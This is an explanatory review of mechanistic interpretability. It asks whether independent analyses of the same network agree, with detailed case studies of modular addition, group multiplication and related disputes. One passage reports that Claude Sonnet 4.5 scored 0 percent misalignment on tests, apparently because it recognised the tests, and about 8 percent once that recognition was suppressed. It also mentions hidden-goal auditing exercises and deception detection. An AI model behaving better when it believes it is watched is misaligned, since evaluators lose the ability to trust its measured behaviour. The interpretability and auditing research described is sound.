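# Do independent analysts agree when they explain the same neural network?

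## What it means for two accounts of a network to agree

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure changes these values, example by example, until the function performs some task well. The developers usually end up with a system that works but whose inner workings they cannot explain. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained network gets from input to output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses.

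For a handful of networks and tasks, more than one team has published an explanation, or researchers have applied more than one method. Whether the results agree affects how far to trust any of them. But explanations can agree in several senses, and two may agree in one sense and disagree in another.

### One small transformer

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network small enough to describe completely. It is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its task is modular addition, which here means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. For 17 and 100, the answer is 4. The input is three units, called tokens: the first number, the second number and an equals sign.

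The *weights* are the numbers that the network adjusts during training and that stay fixed afterward. This network has a little over 200,000 of them. A *checkpoint* is one saved set of trained weights. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. The sums 17 + 100 and 17 + 50 use the same weights but produce different activations.

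Each token first becomes a list of 128 numbers, its embedding. This list then serves as a running total, because every component takes its input from it and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Four *attention heads* act first, moving information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. They are needed here because the network produces its answer at the equals sign, which carries no information about either number. Next, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), made up of 512 simple neurons, transforms the information at each position separately. An MLP can also be a whole network by itself. Finally, the network converts the total at the equals sign into 113 *logits*, one score for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest score. A language model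 works in the same way, with more layers and one logit for every token in its vocabulary.

An analyst can print every weight and activation in this computation and still have no idea why the answer is 4. Elhage and colleagues compare explaining the network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The analyst hopes to produce an *account*, which is a stated explanation of how a network produces a behaviour, covering which parts matter, what they compute, or both. The *analyst* may be a research team, a single researcher or an AI agent.

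### The analyst's tools

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to some analyst, carries out a behaviour. "Heads 0 and 2 and the MLP do the addition" would be a claim about a circuit in the small transformer. Analysts describe circuits at different levels of detail. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which set out the idea for image-recognition networks, uses features as the nodes of a circuit, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses whole attention heads. Two circuits described at different levels of detail can be hard to compare.

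*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or its value on another input. An analyst might zero out head 2 on every sum and count how many answers become wrong. Wang and colleagues prefer averages, arguing that zero is arbitrary and that later components may depend on the component's usual value.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activations on one input with its activations on another, to see how the output changes. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), an analyst saves one component's activations while a language model processes "The Louvre is in", inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The patch changes only what differs between the two prompts, whereas ablating the component could do damage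 for many reasons, since its activations may also encode that the sentence is in English or that it states a fact about a place.

*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour. To measure it, Wang and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the circuit's score with the full network's. If the small transformer got every sum right and a proposed circuit alone got 90 percent right, the circuit would be fairly faithful but still missing something.

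A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity out of a network's internal activity. One could train a probe to detect, from the activations at the equals sign, whether the two numbers added up to more than 112 and so wrapped around. Success would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

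### "Where" and "what"

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split an explanation of this kind into two parts. The "what" is an algorithm that approximates the network's behaviour and tracks its internal steps. The "where" is the set of network parts that carry out the algorithm. Wang and colleagues give both parts for how a language model picks the right name to finish a sentence. Their "what" is a three-step procedure that a person could follow by hand, and their "where" is a list of 26 attention heads.

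Some analysts find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute. Others write down a candidate algorithm and then search the activations for places that behave like its variables. Two analysts who start in these different ways have made different choices before either has a result.

Accounts can also differ without conflicting. A description of a network as "adding two numbers" and a description of the trigonometry by which it adds them are both correct if either is, because one is a coarser view of the same process. Méloux and colleagues therefore count two explanations as incompatible only when they address the same behaviour, simplify the network in the same way, and still name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. That is a sensible rule, and a demanding one to apply to published work, where two teams rarely simplify in quite the same way. (Whether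 the usual tests leave only one explanation standing, a property known as identifiability, is a further question.)

### Four degrees of agreement

The split into "where" and "what" is still too coarse for comparing real accounts. Four degrees of agreement are worth keeping apart:

1. *Same components.* Both accounts pick out the same heads, neurons or layers.
2. *Same role for each component.* Both give each of those parts the same job, such as "this head copies the previous word forward".
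3. *Same algorithm.* Both describe the same procedure from input to output, wherever in the network they put it.
4. *Same predictions on new inputs.* Both imply the same behaviour on inputs, or under interventions, that neither analyst has tried.

Sameness of algorithm is the hardest of these to define. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. A network can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, or it can count duplicates, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no repeats must include them all. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. They then compared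 the networks' internal activity on a scale where 0 means clearly different and 1 means indistinguishable. The different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against one another on average, and sorting against counting scored 0.01. So two analysts who both report "it sorts" may well disagree about which sorting procedure the network uses.

Sharkey and colleagues treat prediction as the basic test of any hypothesis about a network. Olah and colleagues are more specific, saying that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. But how much it means for two accounts to make the same predictions depends on the inputs tested. The sorter and the duplicate-finder give the same answer on every list of ten numbers drawn from 1 to 10, but they disagree on a list of the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 11, which has no duplicates and is not a rearrangement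 of the numbers 1 to 10.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example of how two accounts can reach one degree of agreement but not another. In their imaginary language model, only two components matter for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit for "Prize".

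Suppose analyst A patches activations from random words into the run on "Nobel Peace" and looks for whatever breaks the answer. A finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, because the answer depends on all of them. Analyst B patches in the opposite direction, from "Nobel Peace" into a run on random words, and looks for whatever restores the answer. B finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output alone doesn't restore the answer, because the neuron also needs input from "Peace". A therefore publishes a circuit that includes the head, while B's leaves it out. Neither has made an experimental error, since A found which components are necessary and B found which are sufficient. Although their circuits contain different components, both analysts may well describe the same algorithm, in which the model predicts "Prize" after "Nobel Peace".

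Analyst C might list exactly the same parts as A but hold that the head passes on only the fact that some surname came before. A and C would then agree on the components but disagree on the head's role, and therefore on the algorithm. The model's behaviour on "Nobel Peace" would not reveal this disagreement, but testing it on "Mandela Peace" would settle it, because C expects "Prize" there and A does not.

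For most purposes, A agrees more closely with B than with C, but counting shared components would rate A and C as a perfect match and A and B as a poor one. Overlap in components is the easiest degree of agreement to compute, so it is tempting to use it in place of the other three.

### The same network, or only the same task

So far the analysts have all studied the same model. In practice they often do not, and published comparisons mix three situations.

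In the cleanest comparison, both analysts study the same checkpoint. The weights are identical, so any difference between the accounts must come from the method, its settings, the choice of inputs or the analyst's judgement. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a narrow version of this, in which one method for breaking a network into parts was run twice on the same small language model from different random starting points. The two runs produced highly similar input directions. A *re-analysis* is a fresh study of a checkpoint that someone else has already explained. A *replication* repeats a study's procedure, on the same checkpoint or a newly trained one, to see whether it gives the same result.

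Often each analyst trains a new network of the same design on the same data. Because training starts from random weights, the two networks can perform equally well but differ internally. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that an attention head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two training runs. Trott offers five other possible criteria for calling two heads the same: the same function, a similar depth in the network, emergence at a similar point in training, the same relations to other components, or a similar geometric arrangement of weights. Two heads can match on one criterion but not on another. Trott tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, over nine training runs at each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. These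 heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps with little variation between runs, but their positions varied considerably more.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether two teams using the same design and the same data would end up with the same attention heads. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller designs and matched heads across copies by how similar their attention patterns were, with 1 as a perfect match. In one eight-layer design, the average match was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Two analysts studying separate copies could therefore report middle-layer heads that have no close counterpart in the other's network, even if neither made a mistake.

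Accounts can differ without any disagreement between analysts. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes how a single researcher reverse-engineered by hand three 12-layer transformers trained on the same retrieval task. Apart from the first attention head, the three circuits were very different, so the researcher's three accounts differed too.

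In the remaining case, the networks perform the same task but differ in design, which adds another source of variation. A circuit in a network with attention heads cannot match one in a plain MLP component for component, though the two networks might use the same algorithm.

Comparisons across networks test both the analysts and *universality*, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same mechanisms. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as an openly speculative claim, with what they called anecdotal evidence from vision networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, later distinguished two versions. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways, while weak universality holds only that there are common principles, which each network realises in somewhat arbitrary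 features and circuits. If only the weak version is true, competent analysts of separate networks should expect to agree on the algorithm but differ over the features and circuits that implement it.

Agreement between accounts of two separately trained networks is easier to interpret than disagreement. If the accounts agree, that is some evidence both for universality and for the analysts' accuracy, because they would probably not have matched if the networks differed or the analysts had erred. If they disagree, the analysts may have erred or the networks may differ. Finding out which requires re-analysing one of the original checkpoints or applying a single method to both networks.

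### The five cases

Five behaviours have attracted enough separate study to compare.

- Modular addition is the task of the small transformer above, which several teams have set for small networks of various designs.
- Group multiplication generalises it: the network learns to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for instance two ways of reordering five objects, into the single element that has the same effect.
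- Induction heads are attention heads in language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of whatever followed it then.
- Indirect object identification is the task of ending a sentence like "Anna met Tom in the park, and Tom handed a ball to" with the right name, "Anna", and researchers have studied it above all in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads and publicly available weights.
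- Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and the question about it is whether its activations contain a representation of the board.

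## Four views of what agreement and disagreement show

Published accounts of the same task often conflict, and researchers interpret the conflict differently. Some see it as an early stage of understanding, some blame the field's tests, and some blame analysts' inconsistent methods. Others doubt that anyone needs a single correct account.

### The partial-accounts view

On this view, accounts that seem to conflict each describe part of the same mechanism, and later work combines them. Group multiplication is the standard example. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for it, and Stander, Yu and colleagues proposed another in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but neither had explained how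 the neurons combine, and that a third account could cover both.

Modular addition has a similar history. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported that small networks learn one of two algorithms. Both place the two input numbers on a circle, but the "clock" adds their angles and the "pizza" averages their positions. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that these are two versions of a single, more abstract procedure. They compare it to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of linked points. One program may store the points in a linked list and another in a queue, so their compiled code differs a good deal, but programmers call both breadth-first search. If they are right, the earlier analysts mistook two implementations of the same algorithm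 for different algorithms.

Different accounts can be reconciled too easily, because any two networks that add correctly share an algorithm if the description is coarse enough ("they add"). A unifying account is worth having only if it implies something that the older accounts did not, and McCracken and colleagues' account does. Neurons in these networks respond to the inputs in repeating waves, and the theory implies that most designs need only a few different wave frequencies, a number that grows with the logarithm of the modulus (the modulus was 113 in the small transformer described earlier). The team found this growth when they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes.

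An attempt to join two accounts can also come closer to rejecting one than to merging them. Later in 2025, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) re-analysed a clock checkpoint and a pizza checkpoint that Zhong and colleagues had released. The two checkpoints had nearly identical internal geometry, which matched the pizza account. The team concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

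People who hold this view don't always agree on the merged account either. McCracken and colleagues side with Stander's team on group multiplication and treat Chughtai's algorithm as refuted, whereas Wu and colleagues keep part of each account.

### The non-uniqueness view

Méloux and colleagues ask whether there is a single explanation for analysts to converge on. They borrow identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 cannot identify them, because they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, Méloux and colleagues found that many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour pass the same tests, including tens of thousands for one tiny network that computes the logical function XOR.

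The result matters because analysts cannot list every candidate explanation for larger networks. Instead, they propose one, test it, and publish it if it passes. This procedure does not show how many others would also have passed. It also suits the human preference for one coherent story over several competing ones, which Méloux and colleagues document using psychology research.

Méloux and colleagues found that looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They accept that large language models may differ from the toy networks they studied, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

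The weaker version of this view is that today's tests are too permissive. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for every component it leaves out. If such tests worked, fewer explanations would survive, perhaps only one. The stronger version is that no test could narrow them to one. There is a precedent in classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues leave open which version is true of neural networks.

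Either version changes what agreement shows. If thousands of explanations would pass and two analysts still arrive at the same one, the network alone can't explain why they agree. More likely, they used the same method, started from the same hypothesis, or had read the same paper.

The network itself may also contain several mechanisms. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models run many mechanisms in parallel, and that several combinations can each suffice for a task without any one being indispensable. They compare a model to a jury that would have reached the same verdict without one cluster of jurors. Two analysts of such a model could report different circuits, each sufficient for the behaviour, and both be right. This fits the partial-accounts view, since a complete account would list both circuits. But it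 also means that evidence for one circuit is not, by itself, evidence against another.

### The methods view

The methods view is that most real conflicts come from differences in method, as in the earlier "Nobel Peace" example, where analysts A and B published different circuits because they patched activations in opposite directions. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that the choice of altered prompt can change the outcome of activation patching, and that switching the measurement from logits to probabilities can reverse the ranking of important components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders raised a related problem in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). If choices like these cause the conflicts, shared rules should remove many of them. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop such rules and audit studies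 against them, much as biologists agreed on the minimum that a study using microarrays (chips that measure gene activity) must report.

Their leading example is again group multiplication. Lan and colleagues describe the two original accounts as partially correct but incomparable because of inconsistent methods. Wu and colleagues give a somewhat different diagnosis. They used the same task and network design as both earlier teams and traced the conflict to structure that both teams had overlooked. They also complain that a lack of rigorous evaluation let researchers reach divergent explanations. The case therefore supports harder tests more clearly than it supports uniform settings.

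Uniform settings also carry a risk, because teams that all ablate components in the same way will agree more often whether or not they are right. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Some of the rules they favour would guard against this, such as running a method on a randomised network, where there is nothing to find, to check that it stops producing convincing results. That tests whether the method deserves trust, rather than whether everyone applies it in the same way.

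### The pragmatic view

Explanations may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view as one response to their own findings. On this view, an explanation is adequate if it helps people predict and control a network's behaviour and make decisions, even if an incompatible explanation would do equally well. They cite a dispute over a method that locates a variable in a network's activations and edits it. Critics showed that such edits can work by activating normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misdescribes the mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the explanation was still useful for prediction and control.

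Two large laboratories have since moved towards judging interpretability by its uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Their co-authors include Chughtai, who, with Nanda, led the original accounts of modular addition and group multiplication. The paper attributes the field's practical successes to understanding that was highly incomplete but useful.

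Their main example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a misalignment rate of 0 percent on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers found and subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition, the measured rate rose to about 8 percent. They did not need a full account of how the model recognises a test, let alone the only correct one.

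A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of models fully. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

Lan and colleagues object that "it works" also needs a definition, because a technique for steering a model may succeed on a benchmark that leaves out the cases that matter. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges this risk. In their example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a test but fail to detect strategic deception.

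For some uses, it also matters whether an explanation is true. Lindsey lists investigations into why a model misbehaved, which often depend on what it was "thinking" when it acted. If two accounts predict the model's past behaviour equally well but name different causes, they may recommend different repairs, and then it matters a great deal which one is right.

### The missing scoreboard

Self-deception is a risk under all four views. Most machine-learning research has public benchmarks, so a bad idea soon gets a bad score. Interpretability has no comparable score for how well someone understands a network, so an attractive but mistaken explanation can survive for years. When researchers applied standard neuroscience tools, including ablation, to the 6502, a microprocessor whose design is completely known, they got plausible explanations that missed how the chip works.

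The Google DeepMind team's answer is to tie each project to an objective task whose outcome doesn't depend on what the researchers want to believe. The team says it learned this from spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features reconstructed the activations more accurately over time, but nobody could say what the improvement meant. The team learned more by testing a concrete prediction. It expected probes built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. Tasks can also test understanding itself. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues who did not know the goal to discover it.

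Wu and colleagues score explanations differently. They turn an explanation of a network into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. A better explanation should give a higher guarantee, or the same guarantee with less computation. Their own explanation gave a good guarantee for only about half of their networks, which is how they discovered that they did not fully understand the rest. A poor score is weaker evidence than a good one, because turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and a bad translation can give a sound explanation a poor score.

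Even when an explanation can be scored, researchers disagree about what score is good enough. In the 2023 online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a defender of the field argues that networks could have been an incomprehensible mess and evidently are not. The defender's best example of a thoroughly explained component is an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from copying earlier words inappropriately. The explanation accounts for 77 percent of the head's effect on performance, and a more specific version accounts for 30 to 40 percent.

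The sceptics want explanations of large models to recover closer to 99 percent of performance. The usual scale sets zero at the performance of a network with the relevant part ablated, and on that scale even GPT-2 small recovers most of the performance of the far stronger GPT-4. An explanation could therefore recover 90 percent of GPT-4's performance and cover only what much weaker models already do. The defender replies that ablation itself disturbs a network, so the test may cause some of the shortfall, and that the differences that matter for safety probably lie in a few crucial places. That may be true, but a single percentage would then be the wrong score, and analysts would have to say in advance which places matter.

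### Where the views part

The four views differ on five questions that evidence can help settle. Their proponents seldom address all five directly, so some answers below are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Partial accounts | Non-uniqueness | Methods | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do rival accounts get reconciled? | Yes, by a fuller account that explains what each got right | Sometimes, but other incompatible accounts would still pass | Mostly, once teams use the same procedures | It matters only if the rivals differ in use |
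| Do component labels survive new tests? | Yes, as true but incomplete descriptions | Often, but so would rival labels | Those from careful experiments do | They need to hold only where people rely on them |
| Do circuits depend on the analyst's settings? | Partly, because different settings expose different parts | Yes, and several would remain under any one setting | Heavily, and fixing the settings removes most of the conflict | Probably, which is harmless if the circuit still predicts and controls |
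| Do the tests single out one explanation? | Not yet, but better tests and fuller accounts will narrow the field | No | Far more nearly, if everyone meets a common standard | They need not |
| Does agreement track truth? | Yes, especially between analysts who began from different ideas | Weakly, since shared habits also produce it | Yes, if the studies pass an audit | Success on an independent task is better evidence |

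The methods view and the non-uniqueness view are the easiest to confuse, because we would expect a great deal of disagreement in published work under either one. Analysts can tell them apart by fixing every setting in advance and searching for all the explanations that pass. If only one passes, the disagreement came from the methods. If many pass, common rules could still get everyone to report the same explanation, but they would agree only by convention.

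It is harder to test whether analysts who agree are more likely to be right, because the test requires networks whose mechanism is already known independently. Researchers can build such networks, but one trained in the ordinary way may not have learned the mechanism they expected, and one forced to use a chosen mechanism may not resemble the networks people want to understand.

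## Rival accounts of networks that do modular addition

Nanda and colleagues gave the first detailed account of a network that does modular addition, and most later accounts either extend or dispute it. Their network is the transformer described earlier, which adds modulo 113. It memorised its training examples early in training but began to get unseen sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern called *grokking*. Their account describes the network as it was at the end of training.

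### Adding angles

A clock adds modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the hand has passed 12. The network does something similar on a circle with 113 positions, at several *frequencies* in parallel. At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, in order. At frequency 14, each number sits 14/113 of a turn after the one before, so they go round 14 times. This network relies on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

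For the sum 17 + 100, the steps are as follows, with the angles for frequency 14.

1. The embedding turns 17 into the cosine and sine of its angle on the circle, about 38 degrees, and 100 into the cosine and sine of 140 degrees.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, 178 degrees. The relevant identities are cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y, so this step needs products of one number's values with the other's.
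3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute the cosine of the gap between the summed angle and c's own angle. The result is 1 for the right answer, 4, which also sits at 178 degrees, and less for all the others.
4. The network adds up the results from the five frequencies to get each logit.

The last step is needed because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. But at frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

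The evidence is strongest for the network's output. A weighted sum of these cosines at the five frequencies explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly harmed performance. Keeping only those five cut the network's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by 70 percent.

Nanda and colleagues are less definite about the second step, the multiplication, which they attribute to the attention heads and the MLP together. Two of the four heads approximately computed products of sines and cosines, while the other two mainly made the embeddings larger. The MLP's neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Nanda and colleagues do not derive how such neurons multiply. Most of the later disputes are about this step.

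### A solution written by hand

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) worked in the opposite direction, first writing down weights that solve the task and then checking whether training finds them. The network is an MLP with one hidden layer and no attention. It has separate weights for each of the two numbers being added, and its neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU.

In Gromov's solution, a neuron's input is cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where w = 2πf/n is the angle between neighbouring numbers at frequency f. The *phases* φ₁ and φ₂ set where each wave peaks. Squaring this input produces several terms, including cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂). This term contains the summed angle, so squaring serves the same purpose as the trigonometric identities. The neuron's output weights follow a third wave, with phase φ₃. If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, every neuron raises the output for the right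 answer. The remaining terms still have phases that differ from neuron to neuron, and they cancel when there are enough neurons.

Gromov trained networks with two standard procedures, and under both they approximately satisfied the condition on the phases. So this account and the first describe the same algorithm, though Gromov's network multiplies by squaring and the other has attention and ReLU.

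The two solutions do differ in how many frequencies they use. Gromov's uses all of them, about n/2, while the transformer used 5 of a possible 56. McCracken and colleagues traced the difference to network design, though they don't know why design has this effect. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns about n/2 frequencies, and adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer cuts that to a handful.

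The accounts also disagree on a smaller point, the shape of the waves. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks to add modulo 97 and found that the input weights jump between two levels, like a square wave, whereas earlier accounts describe smooth cosines. The phase condition still held almost perfectly. In networks Swaroop built by hand with 128 ReLU neurons, square input waves gave 80 percent accuracy and cosines gave 75 percent. Cosines did better with neurons that square their input. Each shape seems to suit a different kind of neuron, so the finding corrects the description of the parts of Gromov's algorithm but leaves the algorithm itself intact.

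In one of Swaroop's experiments, some networks trained on data with 30 percent wrong labels got only 0.4 percent of unseen sums right. Swaroop read off their frequencies and phases and replaced the weights with ideal waves, which raised accuracy to 95.8 percent. Swaroop concludes that the networks had already encoded most of the algorithm. But the result also shows that a cleaned-up version of a network can succeed where the network fails, so when analysts test an account this way, success is weak evidence about what the network itself does.

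### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* compares two transformers that add modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention. Model A has constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight whatever they are, so its attention layer can add the two embeddings but cannot multiply them. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the MLP receives something different in each. At a single frequency, the formulas are:

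- Clock: (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b))
- Pizza: (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

The clock has already added the angles. The pizza has only added the two points on the circle, as one adds arrows. (Zhong and colleagues take the midpoint, which halves the arrow and changes nothing else.)

For n = 59 and frequency 1, the clock puts the pairs (10, 20) and (0, 30) at the same point on the circle, 183 degrees, because both add up to 30, but the pizza puts them far apart. The length of the pizza's arrow is 2|cos(π(a − b)/n)|, which is about 1.72 for (10, 20) and 0.05 for (0, 30). The numbers 0 and 30 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their arrows nearly cancel.

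The two pizza arrows lie on the same line through the centre, at half the summed angle, but on opposite sides of the centre. A network can therefore find the answer without distinguishing the two sides, but it needs absolute values to do so, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, a few absolute values are enough to recover the full angle from the half angle. The logit for answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

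This factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness, and using several frequencies makes up for it. For the pair (0, 30), the factor on Model A's three main circles is 0.44 at frequency 17, 0.08 at frequency 3 and 0.39 at frequency 44, so two of the three still give a usable signal. With only one circle left in its embedding, Model A got 32.8 percent of sums right.

Zhong and colleagues turned the contrast into two scores that a program can compute for any network:

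- *Distance irrelevance* starts from the logit of the correct answer for every pair of inputs. It divides the typical variation among pairs with the same difference a − b by the variation among all pairs. A score near 0 means that the difference between the inputs accounts for nearly everything, as in a pizza. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.
- *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first number's embedding and in the second's. It is 1 when the two responses are identical, which they should be if the network just adds the embeddings. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B 0.33.

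They treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza, and high gradient symmetricity as a reason to rule out a clock. Neither score is a positive test for a clock, so "clock" is the label for circular networks that don't look like pizzas.

The two algorithms also do not cover every network the team trained. Only 34 percent of its one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed circles. The rest had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and the team left those networks for later study.

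### Re-analysing the released checkpoints

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-analyzed the clock checkpoint and the pizza checkpoint that Zhong's team had released. They grouped each MLP's neurons by frequency and recorded each group's inputs, before ReLU, for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these inputs vary most. In a group from each checkpoint, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance.

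The points would lie in a plane in either a clock or a pizza, but here they fill a disc, as in the pizza. This counts against the clock, which would put them all on the rim. In both checkpoints the neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, and Zhong's team had treated dependence on that distance as the mark of a pizza.

The wider comparison used newly trained networks of four designs: the two kinds of attention, an MLP that adds the two embeddings, and an MLP that concatenates them. The main text appears to give 703 as the total number of networks, but the appendices appear to give it as the number per design. The team recorded which input pair (a, b) made each neuron respond most, then measured the distance between the designs' distributions of these pairs, where 0 means identical. The two attention designs were 0.0237 apart, or 0.0181 when the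 team used the centre of each neuron's response instead of its peak, though a table in an appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210. Each attention design was between 0.17 and 0.21 from the MLP that concatenates the embeddings.

The two attention designs give very similar networks by this measure, but the remaining difference is statistically significant. On gradient symmetricity, the difference is also large, with a distance of 0.78. The paper's table labels this a very strong difference, but its text concludes that the two designs are very close under all metrics.

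A second reason not to call them identical is that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention did carry a term in the summed angle before ReLU. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak source of non-linearity, meaning that it does a little of the multiplying and the MLP does most of it.

This is close to what Nanda's team had reported, with two heads computing products and the MLP doing the rest. The re-analysis therefore counts more against the clock as Zhong's team defined it, where the summed angle is computed before the MLP, than against the account that inspired it. It also leaves unexplained why Model B's correct logits depend much less on a − b than Model A's, since a shared disc does not account for the difference. The team suggests that networks with ordinary attention vary in how well their frequencies complement one another and in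 how far their neurons depart from equal phases. That may explain the difference, but the suggestion is about the design in general and is not based on an analysis of Model B.

The new networks also used different training settings from the originals, so they are not a strict replication. The direct evidence about the released networks comes from one frequency group in each of two checkpoints.

### Would a torus pass for a clock?

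Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also make the wider claim that clocks do not occur naturally. Their argument assumes neurons like Gromov's, whose input is one wave in a plus one wave in b. If each neuron has the same phase for both numbers, a group of them forms the pizza's disc. If the two phases are independent, the group forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which takes four dimensions because each number has its own circle. These assumptions rule out a clock, so the theorem alone cannot show that clocks are rare. Whether they are rare depends on whether real neurons fit the assumptions, and most neurons in the first layer do.

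Networks trained since then look at first like counterexamples. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs to add modulo 31 with many different learning rules. Every network they checked scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, well above Model B's 0.85. On the scale from *The Clock and the Pizza*, these scores indicate very clear clocks.

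But a torus would score the same as a clock. Changing a or b only shifts a neuron's two waves. If the phases are independent and spread evenly over many neurons, the whole collection looks the same after the shift, except that the output peak moves with a + b. The correct answer's logit then does not depend on a − b. This holds for ReLU neurons as well as squaring ones, so Gromov's hand-written solution would also score like a clock.

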